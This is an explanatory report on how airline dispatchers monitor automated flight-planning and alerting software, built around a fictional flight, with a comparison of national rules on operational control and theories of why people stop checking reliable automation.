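# Automation complacency and human monitoring in airline operations control

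## What an airline operations control centre does

An airline operations control centre is the room where an airline plans its flights, follows them to landing, and rearranges aircraft and crews when something disrupts the schedule. Dispatchers, called flight operations officers in many countries, plan individual flights and follow them from the ground after take-off. In the United States and some other countries, the dispatcher shares legal responsibility for the flight with the pilot in command (the captain).

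*How Airline Dispatchers Manage Flights* (Huang, Nneji and Cummings) reports that up to 100 dispatchers at one large American airline covered about 5,000 flights a day. Software has done most of the arithmetic for decades. *Advanced Free Flight Planner and Dispatcher's Workstation Preliminary Design Specification* (Wilson, Wright and Couluris, 1997) describes a prototype research workstation, designed for NASA, that already searched a grid of winds and temperatures for the best route, altitude and speed. Dispatchers still have a good deal of checking to do, and the results they check are nearly always right. This report is about whether people keep checking well under those conditions.

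### Planning Flight 482

Flight 482, a fictional example with invented figures, is a twin-engined jet due to leave Denver for Boston at 1 p.m. For *Managing variability*, Munro and Mogford spent five months observing and interviewing 15 dispatchers, chief dispatchers and air traffic coordinators at three US airlines, where domestic plans had to be ready 60 to 90 minutes before departure. The dispatcher for Flight 482 therefore has until about noon. They list five planning tasks: checking the weather, choosing a route, selecting alternates (airports to use if the destination closes), reviewing notices about airports and airspace, and planning fuel.

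The software proposes the route by treating the airways as a network and looking for the cheapest path, based on fuel, weather and the fees that countries charge for crossing their airspace. Traffic restrictions make this hard. Euler, Maristany de las Casas and Borndörfer (2024), in *Logic-Constrained Shortest Paths for Flight Planning*, worked with around 20,000 restrictions, which change daily. In one of their examples, an aircraft that enters Germany from Switzerland and is bound for southern Britain must leave the European mainland via Bruges. An ordinary search keeps only the cheapest way of reaching each point, so it may keep the path through Switzerland even if the required exit via Bruges makes the full route more expensive. Their algorithm first finds the cheapest route without the restrictions, then checks whether it breaks any. If it does, the algorithm splits the problem into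 cases and searches again.

Dispatchers cannot repeat that search by hand, but they can judge whether the result is sensible by checking that the route avoids forecast storms and closed airspace and that the flight time looks right for the day's winds.

Most commercial flight planning systems treat a single wind forecast as certain, according to *Stochastic Flight Plan Optimization*, a Boeing study by Romani de Oliveira, Altus and colleagues (2023). For example, a system choosing between a route forecast to take 90 minutes and one forecast to take 92 picks the first, even though it might average 93 minutes across the range of possible weather. In one of the study's computer experiments, flights planned with a whole set of forecasts burned less fuel than conventionally planned ones in 55.8% of cases and more in only 0.4%.

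Suppose the tailwind for Flight 482 is weaker than forecast and the trip takes 14 minutes longer. At 5,000 pounds of fuel an hour, the aircraft burns about 1,200 pounds more. Nothing in the plan would look odd, because every calculation in it is correct.

The dispatcher has more to do when choosing an alternate airport. For a flight to Boston, the software proposes Providence because it is only about 50 miles away and needs little extra fuel. The morning forecast for Providence is acceptable, but both airports are near the coast, and sea fog that closes one can close the other. A dispatcher who thinks of this picks Albany, which is inland, and accepts a heavier fuel load.

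| Fuel for Flight 482 (pounds) | Alternate: Providence | Alternate: Albany |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 300 | 300 |
| Denver to Boston | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Boston to alternate | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Reserve (45 minutes) | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Extra for delays | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 25,500 | 27,000 |

If the dispatcher misses the point about fog, the error looks like a legal plan with a slightly lower fuel bill.

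The software collects notices and equipment faults, and the dispatcher has to spot the one that matters, such as a closed runway at Albany or a broken component that the airline may leave unrepaired for now but that makes the aircraft burn more fuel. Dispatchers told Munro and Mogford that missing a small detail in this material was among their greatest worries. Such an error shows up as an item that is in the paperwork but has no effect on the plan.

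Fuel calculations start from the zero fuel weight, which is the weight of the aircraft and everything aboard except fuel. This figure begins as an estimate and then changes. At all three airlines it appeared in a table with one row per flight and an average of 27 columns, and the only sign of a change was a different number in the cell. Dispatchers copied the last value into a notes field so that they could compare it with the current one. At one airline they also added 1,000 pounds to the estimate so that small changes would not force a new calculation, while the load planners were separately adding another 1,000 pounds.

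The estimated weight for Flight 482 is 125,000 pounds. Late cargo and connecting passengers raise it to 129,000, a larger increase than either habit would cover. If the dispatcher is busy with another flight, the fuel plan is still based on the lower weight.

Most of these errors do no visible harm. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues point out that the legal fuel reserves are much larger than the usual prediction errors and so hide them. An aircraft that lands with 1,200 pounds less fuel than planned still has plenty left. This is reassuring for safety, but it also means a dispatcher could overlook many such errors and never hear of one.

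### Release, following and a closed destination

When the plan is ready, the dispatcher issues the dispatch release, which authorises the flight to depart under stated conditions. It contains the route filed with air traffic control and the fuel, weights, equipment faults and weather used in the plan. Software assembles and distributes the release, but the dispatcher should confirm that the corrected version is going out. US rules quoted in *Operational Perspective* (Makings, 2022) forbid release by anyone not "thoroughly familiar" with the weather on the route. An undetected error at this step might be as mundane as sending the aircraft the Providence version after the Albany plan is finished.

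The captain reviews the release and can ask for changes, most often for more fuel. This provides a second check, but it is weaker against bad input because the release is built from the same forecast and weights the dispatcher used. *Automation and the Dispatcher*, a slide presentation from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) (Jansen, 2016), lists the opposite problem, pilots and dispatchers working from different information, among the things that could go wrong. It also lists bad input, over-reliance on automation and too many programs running at once, but gives no figures for how often any of these happens.

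After departure, the dispatcher begins flight following, which means tracking the flight and passing on any information that affects its safety. The software plots the aircraft's position, compares actual with planned fuel burn, and raises alerts. Bob Oberstar, an international flight-control supervisor at Delta Air Lines, says the dispatcher keeps looking for anything that has changed since the plan was made until the aircraft has arrived safely.

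Two hours into Flight 482, fog stops arrivals at Boston and Providence, and the dispatcher receives an alert. The software can compute a new route to Albany and the fuel remaining on arrival. The dispatcher checks that the weather at Albany is still suitable for landing, the runway is open and other diverted flights have not filled the parking stands. The dispatcher and captain then agree on what to do.

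With the weak tailwind, the earlier choice of alternate determines whether the aircraft can divert from Boston to Albany without using its reserve. With the Albany plan, it would reach Boston with 7,500 pounds and could go on to land at Albany with 4,500, which is 800 above the reserve. With the Providence plan, it would reach Boston with 6,000 and land at Albany with 3,000, which is 700 below the reserve. Albany lies west of Boston, so a crew that hears early can turn off before reaching the coast and save most of the difference.

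The hardest error to notice at this stage is a missing alert. If the weather feed has frozen, or someone has set the alert threshold wrongly, Flight 482 looks the same as a flight with no problem.

### The other desks

Kim (2018), in *Who is the Dispatcher*, a presentation from Southwest Airlines, distinguishes two functions with similar names. Operational control is authority over starting, conducting, diverting or ending a flight, and it covers safety and compliance. Operations control covers making commercial decisions and repairing disrupted schedules.

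The network or fleet desk has to find another aircraft for the evening departure from Boston that Flight 482's jet was going to fly. Crew schedulers work out whether the pilots can legally continue, and maintenance controllers decide whether the aircraft can leave Albany with its existing faults. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues, 2025) describes how airlines typically make plans for aircraft first, then crews, then passengers. It argues that software should solve for all three together, but notes that control centres have made only limited use of such tools, partly because people need to stay involved in the decisions. A disruption can affect many other flights. Kim traces one Norfolk–Baltimore flight, through possible passenger connections, to more than 820 others.

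These desks also supply data to the dispatcher. A fault that maintenance records wrongly, or a weight that load planning sends late, appears in the flight plan like any other number.

### Watching many flights by exception

A pilot monitors one aircraft, but a domestic dispatcher at the airline that Huang and colleagues visited handles 30 to 45 flights in a nine-hour shift, with 15 to 20 in the air at any moment. This leaves an average of 12 to 18 minutes per flight for all tasks, including planning, which takes 2 to 15 minutes. The airline regarded 45 to 48 flights as difficult for one person to manage safely and efficiently. The long-haul dispatcher in OPSGROUP's *A juggling act* releases 22 to 27 flights in twelve hours, and the longest can each take up to two hours to plan.

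The workload is also uneven. Dispatchers told Huang and colleagues that they might take three to five calls on a fine day and over a hundred on a bad one. In *Workload Balancing for Airline Flight Dispatchers*, Turhan (2025) contrasts this simultaneous oversight of many flights with the work of pilots and air traffic controllers, who typically deal with flights or sectors one after another. The contrast holds for pilots but is slightly overstated for controllers, who also watch several aircraft at once.

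Nobody can study 20 flights continuously while planning others, so suppliers sell software for managing by exception, which monitors every flight and flags those that seem to need attention. Jeppesen's *How management by exception helps flight operations teams cut through the noise* presents this as an alternative to "monitoring every flight equally". SITA's *Mission Watch* (2024) brochure advertises more than 30 configurable alert settings, including position, altitude, weather, airport status and fuel. If the supplier's figures in a webinar notice on Aircraft IT (2026) are right, the practice is already widespread, with over 3,500 dispatchers at 110 airlines using that product alone.

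A pilot can read the fuel directly from a gauge, but a dispatcher looking at a screen with no alerts sees only that the software has not flagged a problem. To check the fuel, the dispatcher has to open the flight. A dispatcher who opens only the flagged flights will catch false alarms but will have great difficulty catching problems the software missed.

### The terms for what can go wrong

Most research on how people monitor automation comes from cockpits and air traffic control, probably because laboratories can simulate a single console fairly well and failures in those settings leave recordings and accident reports. Dispatchers work on private company systems, and Huang and colleagues could not obtain the logs for confidentiality reasons. Munro and Mogford found that studies of the daily mental demands of dispatching were often missing.

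The vocabulary of monitoring research can be applied to operations control with some care. *Vigilance* is the ability to keep noticing rare signals over a long period. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, describe it as falling during long spells of supervising automation. For example, a dispatcher in the eighth hour of a quiet shift could look at a flight's fuel figures and fail to register that they have fallen below plan, whether the figures are on a screen or in a paper log.

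*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its chance of failure warrants, so that failures are missed or found late. For example, a dispatcher who is rested and wide awake may never open the fuel figures because an alert has always come when one was needed. Definitions in the literature generally require monitoring below some normative rate, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a scale for measuring the tendency. This is hard to apply in dispatch, because an airline that buys alerts so that its staff need not look at every flight has to decide how often they should look anyway. Until it does, calling a particular dispatcher complacent is partly a matter of opinion.

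*Automation bias* is the use of automated advice in place of one's own search and judgement, which leads people to follow wrong advice or miss what the advice leaves out. The dispatcher who accepts Providence because the software offered it shows automation bias. So does one who checks properly by reading both coastal forecasts, feels uneasy, and still defers to the suggestion. Researchers usually treated complacency and bias separately until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a joint account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). The two overlap in practice, and either could have led a dispatcher to miss the fog.

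A person is *out of the loop* when automation has been running a process and the person no longer knows its state well enough to take over. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, attribute the condition to a combination of complacency and declining vigilance. On Flight 482, the software has revised the route twice, and the dispatcher has approved both changes without much thought. When Boston closes, the dispatcher does not know why the aircraft is 1,200 pounds short of fuel or how long it could hold. Shift changes give some idea of how slowly a dispatcher regains that knowledge. At the airline Huang and colleagues studied, the outgoing dispatcher spends 15 to 20 minutes briefing the incoming one, who then waits about 30 more minutes before making any dispatching decisions.

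*Skill loss* is a decline in the ability to do a task unaided after automation has been doing it. For example, when the planning system fails, a dispatcher who could once build Flight 482's fuel plan from tables of winds and fuel burn may no longer be able to. A briefing on the flight would not help, because the dispatcher may already know the flight well but not how to do the calculation.

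## Who must watch the flight under different countries' rules

National law determines whether anyone on the ground must follow Flight 482 after take-off, and whether that person can stop it. A US airline flying scheduled passengers must have a dispatcher who follows the flight and can stop it. A British airline does not have to employ a licensed dispatcher. Neither country sets how often someone must check a flight, so the law provides no normal rate of checking by which to judge whether a dispatcher is complacent.

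### The international minimum

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes standards that its member states turn into national law. A provision worded with "shall" is a standard, and a state that departs from it must notify ICAO. A provision worded with "should" is only a recommendation.

ICAO's *Annex 6 Operation of Aircraft* (2022), in its November 2025 version, makes the airline responsible for operational control. The airline may delegate that responsibility to the captain, and also to a dispatcher if its approved method of supervising flights uses dispatchers, which the standard does not require. When it certifies the airline, the national authority judges whether the method suits the operation.

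Annex 6 defines a dispatcher as a suitably qualified person, "whether licensed or not", who supports, briefs or assists the captain. Where an airline uses one, the dispatcher helps to prepare the flight and its plan, and during the flight sends the captain information that may be necessary for safety. If the tracking system cannot locate the aircraft and nobody can reach the crew, the dispatcher must tell air traffic control. These duties do not include the power to cancel or divert a flight, so a dispatcher has that power only if the airline or national law grants it. The captain must approve and sign the flight plan, while the dispatcher signs it "where applicable".

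Tracking rules require every airline to be able to track its aircraft throughout the area where it flies. Over oceans, where air traffic control may receive positions less often than every 15 minutes, large passenger aircraft must report theirs automatically at least that often. ICAO recommends the same interval elsewhere for a wider range of aircraft, and a national authority can allow longer gaps after a risk assessment. These rules concern the supply of data, so an airline could meet the reporting interval even if nobody had looked at the tracking screen for two hours.

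Annex 6 requires states to regulate the duty and rest periods of pilots and cabin crew because tired people are less alert. It has no equivalent requirement for dispatchers, although vigilance declines in a control room too. National law and the employer determine whether a dispatcher may work a twelve-hour night shift.

### What a dispatcher has to know

States choose whether to license dispatchers. A state that licenses them or accepts some other proof of qualification must apply the requirements in ICAO's *Annex 1 Personnel Licensing* (2022), so on paper licensed and unlicensed dispatchers meet the same standard. In practice, a government examiner checks licensed dispatchers, while the airline's own training department often checks unlicensed ones.

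Applicants must be at least 21. They can qualify through two years in related work, such as flying for an airline or controlling air traffic, through one year as an assistant dispatcher, or through an approved course. They must also have worked under a dispatcher's supervision for at least 90 working days in the six months before applying.

The skills on the list include analysing weather, applying operating limits and recognising errors. Applicants must also show that they can find the best flight path and create accurate "manual and/or computer generated flight plans". The "and/or" matters for skill loss because it allows a state to license someone who has only ever produced plans with software and would struggle if the software failed. Of the 21 subjects in the knowledge requirement, only the "basic principles of computer-assisted planning systems" deals directly with automation.

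Annex 6 also requires a dispatcher, before starting duty, to have completed the airline's own course and, within the previous 12 months, to have flown in the cockpit over an area that he or she supervises. ICAO recommends requalification after 12 consecutive months away from the job. The equivalent rule for air traffic controllers is stricter, since their ratings lapse after a period of absence that the authority sets at six months or less. Controllers also need a medical certificate, which the dispatcher licence does not require.

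Both rules measure time away from work, so a dispatcher who has worked every week for ten years easily meets them, even without having built a fuel plan by hand in that time.

According to a working paper for the ICAO Assembly, a newer training manual, Doc 10106, came out in December 2020, but many ICAO documents still cited the older Doc 7192. The November 2025 version of Annex 6 still cites the older manual in its dispatcher chapter.

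### The United States

The US rules for airlines, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 121—Operating Requirements*, cover three kinds of operation. Domestic operations are, broadly, scheduled flights within the country. Flag operations are scheduled flights abroad, and supplemental operations are mostly charter and cargo flights.

For domestic flights, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.533 Responsibility for operational control* makes the captain and dispatcher jointly responsible for planning before departure, delays and the dispatch release. The dispatcher alone is responsible for monitoring the flight's progress and issuing the information needed for its safety. The dispatcher must also cancel or redispatch the flight if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely as planned. Redispatching means issuing a new release while the flight is in the air, for example to a different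 destination. The rule for flag operations, *§ 121.535 Responsibility for operational control*, is almost identical, but it requires the dispatcher to issue "necessary instructions and information" rather than only information.

Either the captain or the dispatcher can prevent a departure. Under *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release*, both must sign the release, and they may sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely. Once the aircraft is airborne, section 121.627 bars the captain from continuing towards an airport if either of them believes the flight cannot be completed safely, unless the captain sees no safer course. The captain therefore makes the final decision in an emergency.

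Under Section 121.557(b), a dispatcher who learns of an emergency before the captain does must tell the captain and record the captain's decision. A dispatcher who cannot reach the captain must declare an emergency and do whatever seems necessary. The FAA (2010) answered a request to interpret this authority in a letter, which suggests that its limits were not obvious to everyone working under it.

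The duty to monitor is much less precise. The rule requires "monitoring the progress of each flight" but gives no interval. That phrase appears in both the 2014 official print of the Code and the 2025 text. If a dispatcher has 20 flights in the air and opens only the three that the software has flagged, the airline could reasonably say that the dispatcher and the alerting system are together monitoring all 20. An inspector might disagree, but the rule contains no number to support the objection.

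US dispatchers need an FAA certificate, which requires them to be at least 23 and to pass a knowledge test and a practical test. Section 121.465 generally limits a scheduled duty period to ten consecutive hours, so the nine-hour shift that Huang and colleagues observed was within the limit. Part 121 requires the airline to provide enough dispatchers for proper operational control, but it sets no maximum number of flights per dispatcher. The 45 to 48 flights that the airline in Huang and colleagues' study considered difficult was therefore the airline's own estimate.

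For supplemental operations, *§ 121.537 Responsibility for operational control* instead makes the captain and the airline's director of operations jointly responsible for starting, continuing, diverting and ending a flight. The director may delegate these functions but not the responsibility for them. The airline must list in its manual everyone it has authorised to exercise operational control, but these people do not need a dispatcher certificate.

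Supplemental airlines must show under *§ 121.125 Flight following system* that they have an approved system for following flights. Under *§ 121.127 Flight following system; requirements*, the system must have adequate facilities and staff to inform both the crew and the people exercising operational control, and a means of communication for monitoring each flight. A director of operations cannot personally follow every aircraft, so the person who notices fog at Boston may well work in a different building from the manager responsible for the decision.

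Joint responsibility, even with a shared signature, does not reliably keep commercial pressure out of safety decisions either. According to an FAA advisory circular, US accident investigators wanted the agency to tell airlines to stop suggesting that crews continue a flight to keep to the schedule. They also wanted inspectors to check that dispatchers and maintenance controllers were trained to support pilots dealing with a dangerous malfunction.

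### Canada's three grades

Canada matches the system to the airline. Transport Canada's *Standard 725* sets out three types of operational control:

- Type A applies to passenger airlines that have more than six large aircraft and complex operations, meaning for example more than 18 flights a day or a mixture of domestic and international routes.
- Type B applies to passenger airlines with smaller aircraft, or with a few large ones in a simpler operation.
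- Type C applies to cargo-only aircraft, passenger aircraft with fewer than 20 seats, and airlines with up to three propeller aircraft of 20 to 59 seats.

An airline may choose a higher grade than it needs.

Under Types A and B in Canada, the dispatcher and captain share authority over the flight plan until the captain accepts it. If they disagree, they follow the airline's policy for resolving disputes, or take the most conservative course if it has no policy. After the captain accepts the plan, they share responsibility for watching the flight. Once the captain releases the brakes for take-off, the captain makes the final decision on any change to the plan, and the dispatcher mainly advises.

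The standard separates two terms that people in the industry often confuse. *Flight watch* means keeping current information on the flight's progress and monitoring "all factors and conditions" that might affect its plan. *Flight following* means monitoring progress, supplying operational information that the captain requests, and raising the alarm if the flight is overdue or missing. Under Type C, the captain alone is responsible for flight watch, and the person on the ground does only flight following. That person may pass on weather information but may not analyse or interpret it. On Flight 482, a Type C flight follower could read out the forecasts for Boston and Providence but would exceed the role by adding that sea fog tends to close both airports.

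Transport Canada goes further than ICAO or the FAA in regulating flight-tracking equipment. Captains of flights under Type A operational control normally have to report to the dispatcher at set points, including when fuel falls below the planned minimum. In Canadian domestic and continental US airspace, the airline can replace these reports with automated tracking. The display must show the aircraft's identity, position, track, speed and altitude, and refresh at intervals of less than five minutes. If the airline uses the system as its primary means of flight watch, it must have back-up displays, power supplies and data feeds, and procedures for a system failure.

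These are sensible protections against a display failure, but they do less to address a working display that nobody examines. Unlike an updated position on the display, a radio report interrupts the dispatcher and draws attention to a particular flight. The display is not required to show fuel, so the dispatcher still depends on another data source or on the captain's general duty to share relevant information.

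An airline may also assign planning to one dispatcher and flight watch to another, provided that its manual explains the handover. This could let each dispatcher concentrate on one task, but the second dispatcher, on learning of fog, may not know why the first chose that alternate airport.

The standard sets no limit on flights per dispatcher, but it requires each airline to provide enough dispatchers "based on the air operator's workload analysis". This is more specific than the US wording because an inspector can request the analysis and challenge it. However, the airline writes the analysis itself and saves money by giving each dispatcher more flights.

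Transport Canada is firmer on commercial pressure and requires an airline's organisation chart to show that its commercial function has no authority over operational control. In Kim's terms from the previous section, the people repairing the schedule cannot give orders to the people deciding whether a flight is safe.

### Europe, Japan and the airline audit

The European Union's rule ORO.GEN.110(c) requires an airline to have a system for exercising operational control over its flights. The United Kingdom kept the rule when it left the EU. The UK CAA's guidance, *GM1 ORO.GEN.110(c) Operator responsibilities*, states that the rule does not imply a requirement for licensed dispatchers. An airline that employs flight operations officers should train them on the relevant parts of ICAO's older manual, Doc 7192, and describe the training in its operations manual.

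The EU appears to have moved on to the newer one. *Global Standardization of Operational Control in the Era of AI* (2025), by the International Federation of Airline Dispatchers' Associations (IFALDA), says that EU rules give the captain primary responsibility for operational control, and that an airline may assign parts of it to a dispatcher if the national authority permits. A 2022 decision by the EU's aviation safety agency bases dispatcher training on Annex 1 and Doc 10106. IFALDA writes that the decision "mandates" this training, which may be slightly strong, because the agency uses such decisions to publish accepted ways of complying with the law, and airlines can propose others.

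EU rules also distinguish three levels of attention that an airline gives a flight. Flight following is little more than recording departure and arrival messages to confirm that the aircraft arrived. Flight monitoring adds qualified staff who follow the flight through every phase, exchange safety information with the crew and help in an emergency. Flight watch adds active tracking to confirm that the aircraft is following its route without unplanned deviation or delay. Canadian dispatchers also use the term "flight watch", but theirs centres on anything that might disrupt the plan, whereas the European term centres on the aircraft's path.

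A large European airline may still watch its flights from a control centre much like an American one, with staff who do similar work, because delays and diversions are expensive. However, it does so by choice and can organise the work differently.

Practice also varies outside the EU. Kosovo requires dispatchers to hold a licence, on conditions that follow Annex 1, according to *Flight Dispatchers / Flight Operations Officers (FD/FOO)*, a page from its civil aviation authority (CAAK). Japan goes further than the United States in one respect. Under Article 77 of its Civil Aeronautics Act, the captain of an airline aircraft covered by the rule may not depart or change the flight plan without the approval of the airline's dispatcher. The dispatcher must have passed a government examination. In Canada, the captain does not need a dispatcher's approval to change the flight plan once take-off has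 begun.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, also sets a private standard through its safety audit, which accepts both shared and non-shared systems of operational control. In a non-shared system, only the captain holds the authority. *Operation Control* (2015), a set of online aviation lessons, explains that in a shared system the captain may share authority with a dispatcher or with a designated manager, such as the director of flight operations. "Shared" therefore covers more than joint responsibility with a dispatcher, and would also describe the US supplemental arrangement. An airline can pass the audit with either kind of system, so a pass reveals little about who is watching its flights.

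### The systems compared

| System | Who authorises departure | Dispatcher licence | Must someone on the ground follow the flight? | Who may stop or divert it | Limit on flights per dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO minimum | Captain; dispatcher also signs where applicable | Each state decides | Airline must be able to track it | Whoever holds operational control | None |
| US domestic and flag | Captain and dispatcher | Yes | Yes, the dispatcher | Either; captain has the last word in an emergency | None; "enough" dispatchers |
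| US supplemental | Captain and director of operations | No | Yes, through an approved system | Captain or director | None |
| Canada, Types A and B | Captain and dispatcher | Approved airline training | Yes, flight watch by the dispatcher, shared with the captain | Either before take-off; captain decides afterwards | None; airline's workload analysis |
| Canada, Type C | Captain | No dispatcher needed | Yes, but flight following only | Captain | None |
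| EU and UK | Captain, within the airline's system | Not under the common rule | Depends on the airline's approved system | Captain, and others if the airline gives them authority | None |

Most surprisingly, regulators have specified how often a tracking display must refresh and how many days a trainee must work under supervision, but not how many aircraft one person can look after (last column). A fixed number would admittedly be crude, since twenty flights on a clear day may be easier than five in a snowstorm. A legal maximum might also become a target.

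### Boston closes, under three systems

When fog closes Boston and Providence, Flight 482 has a little under two hours left to fly. It will pass near Albany perhaps 25 minutes before it would reach Boston, so the crew has more than an hour to learn of the closures and divert early.

US domestic rules require the dispatcher to tell the captain about the closure. They agree on Albany, and the dispatcher amends the release. Suppose instead that the captain wants to carry on and hold near Boston in case the fog lifts. With the Albany plan and the weak tailwind, the aircraft would have only 800 pounds of fuel above its reserve, enough for about ten minutes. The dispatcher can object that this is unsafe, and the captain must then turn away unless there is no safer course.

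Suppose Flight 482 is a cargo flight under Canada's Type C. The captain is solely responsible for flight watch and has to find out that Boston has closed, although a flight follower must be available to answer questions. It is not entirely clear whether the follower should volunteer the news. The general definition covers information that the captain requests, while the text for Type C covers information "required by that flight", which a careful airline could read as including a closed destination. A captain who checks the weather every hour will learn of the closure in time, but one who waits until the descent may already have passed Albany.

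Under Type A, the dispatcher would have to keep the captain fully advised. The standard also says they should be able to reach each other within 30 minutes of first trying on a domestic flight, and within an hour on an international one. A 30-minute delay in making contact would leave Flight 482 enough time, but an hour's delay would leave it little to spare.

In the United Kingdom, what happens depends on the airline's own manual. At one airline, a dispatcher might receive the same alert and send the same message as the American dispatcher. Another airline might leave its crews to collect weather reports over the aircraft's data link. Both airlines could comply with the rules, and in both cases the captain would decide where to land.

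All three systems depend on someone seeing the closure. If the weather feed has frozen, the American dispatcher has a duty to pass on information that he or she does not have. The law does not supply the missing alert, although it makes it easier to say afterwards who should have noticed the closure and may encourage the airline to pay for a reliable feed.

### Recent changes

Most of the recent amendments concern documents and workplaces and do not address how attentively anyone must watch a flight. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 restricted remote dispatch in the United States by requiring airlines to dispatch flights from designated dispatch or flight following centres, except when an emergency puts a centre out of use. The restriction keeps dispatchers near colleagues who can take over a desk or question a decision, and near back-up systems that few homes have.

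In November 2024 ICAO added the preliminary flight plan to the dispatcher's duties. An airline can submit this early version to air traffic planners and discuss it with them before filing the final plan. This gives the dispatcher another version to keep consistent with the others. Canada revised its rules on the contents of flight plans in April 2026. A Type A plan now needs 31 listed items and a domestic Type B plan needs 19, including the alternate airport, the fuel figures and the zero fuel weight. A complete list helps a reviewer notice a missing item but not an incorrect one, such as the outdated weight in the plan for Flight 482.

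IFALDA wants larger changes. In its 2025 paper for the ICAO Assembly, it calls for defined tiers of operational control with matching staffing and qualifications, which would resemble Canada's grades but apply worldwide. It also wants tougher questions in ICAO's audits of member states and rules that keep people in charge of AI tools.

### Is joint responsibility safer?

IFALDA argues that leaving operational control to the captain alone creates a single point of failure. In flight, the captain has limited information and depends on a radio or data link for updates, while a dispatcher has continuous access to weather, airport notices and other data through several channels. IFALDA adds that the shared-control systems of the United States and Canada have proved "highly effective in managing risk".

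The first part of this argument is persuasive up to a point. A second person with different information can catch a mistake that the captain cannot see, and one with a legal duty to speak is less likely to assume that someone else already has. Some accidents offer some support, such as Avianca 52, which ran out of fuel near New York in 1990 after its crew had not used a dispatch service for help. The argument is weaker for communications failures, the case IFALDA stresses most, because a dispatcher cannot reach the captain under any system if the link is down. Joint responsibility is most useful when the link works and nobody would otherwise have to use it.

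IFALDA's strongest evidence is that it has observed operations in which one person oversees hundreds of flights a day. Someone overseeing 200 flights in a nine-hour shift would have less than three minutes for each, compared with 12 to 18 minutes at the American airline in Huang and colleagues' study. Nobody can properly check a route, a forecast and a fuel plan in that time, so the person would be relying on the software for nearly everything. IFALDA does not name the airlines or say how common the practice is. Joint responsibility would not automatically prevent it, since the American and Canadian rules also set no numerical limit on workload. Capping or auditing workload would address the problem more directly than requiring joint responsibility.

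One argument for flexible systems is that they suit small airlines. Staffing one dispatch desk day and night takes more than four full-time people on 40-hour weeks, not counting holiday cover. For an airline with three propeller aircraft on short routes, that is a heavy cost for a modest benefit, because the captain can check the weather shortly before departure and will land within the hour. Having one person clearly in charge also has some value, because two people who share a duty may each relax knowing the other is checking, particularly if both are reading the same computer-generated plan.

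This case is weaker for large aircraft on long flights. Canada's exemption for cargo-only aircraft has no weight limit, so a heavy freighter on a long route can operate under Type C. It faces the same fog and burns fuel at the same rate as a passenger jet of the same type. The exemption makes sense if it is based on the number of lives at risk on board, but it is hard to justify on the grounds that a freighter's captain needs less help.

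Data comparing shared and non-shared systems, such as accident rates, would be useful here, but IFALDA's paper has none. The paper also describes American and Canadian dispatchers as licensed, whereas Transport Canada's standard requires training under the airline's approved programme. The two countries, which the paper presents as one model, therefore differ in how dispatchers qualify as well as in who decides after take-off.

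Comparing countries' accident rates would not show how dispatch law affects safety, because countries also differ in weather, airports, aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control, any of which could outweigh the law's effect. Comparing scheduled and supplemental airlines within the United States has a similar problem, because the supplemental airlines' charter and cargo flights more often use unfamiliar airports and fly at night.

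Accidents are also too rare to show whether joint responsibility prevents them. Suppose two regions each have 10 million flights a year and one fatal accident for every 5 million flights (invented figures). Each would expect 20 fatal accidents in a decade. If better dispatching could have affected a tenth of them, and joint responsibility prevented half of those, the region that adopted it would expect 19. Chance alone commonly moves such a total up or down by four or five, so a reduction of one accident per decade would not be detectable in the statistics.

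Researchers could test this better with more frequent events, by measuring how long crews wait to hear that their destination has closed, or how often aircraft land with less than their planned reserve. Canada's grades allow a natural comparison, because an airline with three 50-seat propeller aircraft that buys a fourth has to move from Type C to Type B. Its pilots, routes and weather stay much the same, but a dispatcher takes on part of the flight watch that used to be the captain's alone.

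## Theories of why people stop checking reliable automation

The law does not fix how often a dispatcher must check the software, so this depends largely on the airline and the dispatcher. Psychologists have several explanations for why people check automation less when it is reliable. They developed these explanations mainly for radar operators, industrial control room staff and pilots, so some fit dispatching better than others.

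### Attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed targets late in a watch. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. After about half an hour, they missed more of the jumps. Psychologists call this fall in detection the *vigilance decrement*. Buckley (2016) traces the term to Mackworth's 1948 paper and notes that two competing theories of such lapses remain.

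One theory is that monotony lets the mind wander. Another is that watching for something rare is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. Grier (2003) takes the second view, against a tradition that treated monitoring as tedious but undemanding. Young and Stanton (2002), in *Attention and automation*, propose instead that attentional capacity shrinks when there is little to do. If so, a dispatcher who has had three calls all morning would have less attention available when a storm arrives. The theories lead to different remedies, with breaks for people who are exhausted and more work for those who are underloaded.

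Real faults are also much rarer than laboratory ones. Critical signals typically make up 2% to 5% of events in laboratory research, according to Grier. If one flight plan in 500 had a serious flaw, a dispatcher would be looking for something 10 to 25 times rarer than those signals.

Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that attention declines regardless of expertise or motivation, even among soldiers and experienced meditators. This is a good reason to doubt that airlines can solve the problem with training. However, it does not establish how much a dispatcher's attention declines over nine hours of calls, messages and new plans, which is much more varied work than watching a dial.

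The vigilance decrement probably matters most for flight following on a quiet night. It explains less about planning, where dispatchers open one plan at a time and can skip a check even when they are alert.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In "Ironies of automation" (1983), a short paper about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge blamed the design of the job. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate and to make sure that the automation works. People do this monitoring badly. The essay *Attention-Boosting Protocols* cites her view that it is "impossible even for a highly motivated human being" to keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens.

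Bainbridge also pointed out that a computer's decisions are hard for people to check. Designers give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster. People therefore cannot work through the decision themselves and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Dispatchers are in this position whenever the software proposes a route.

Requiring people to write readings in a log does not guarantee that they pay attention, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. For example, dispatchers might copy the zero fuel weight into a notes field without noticing the value.

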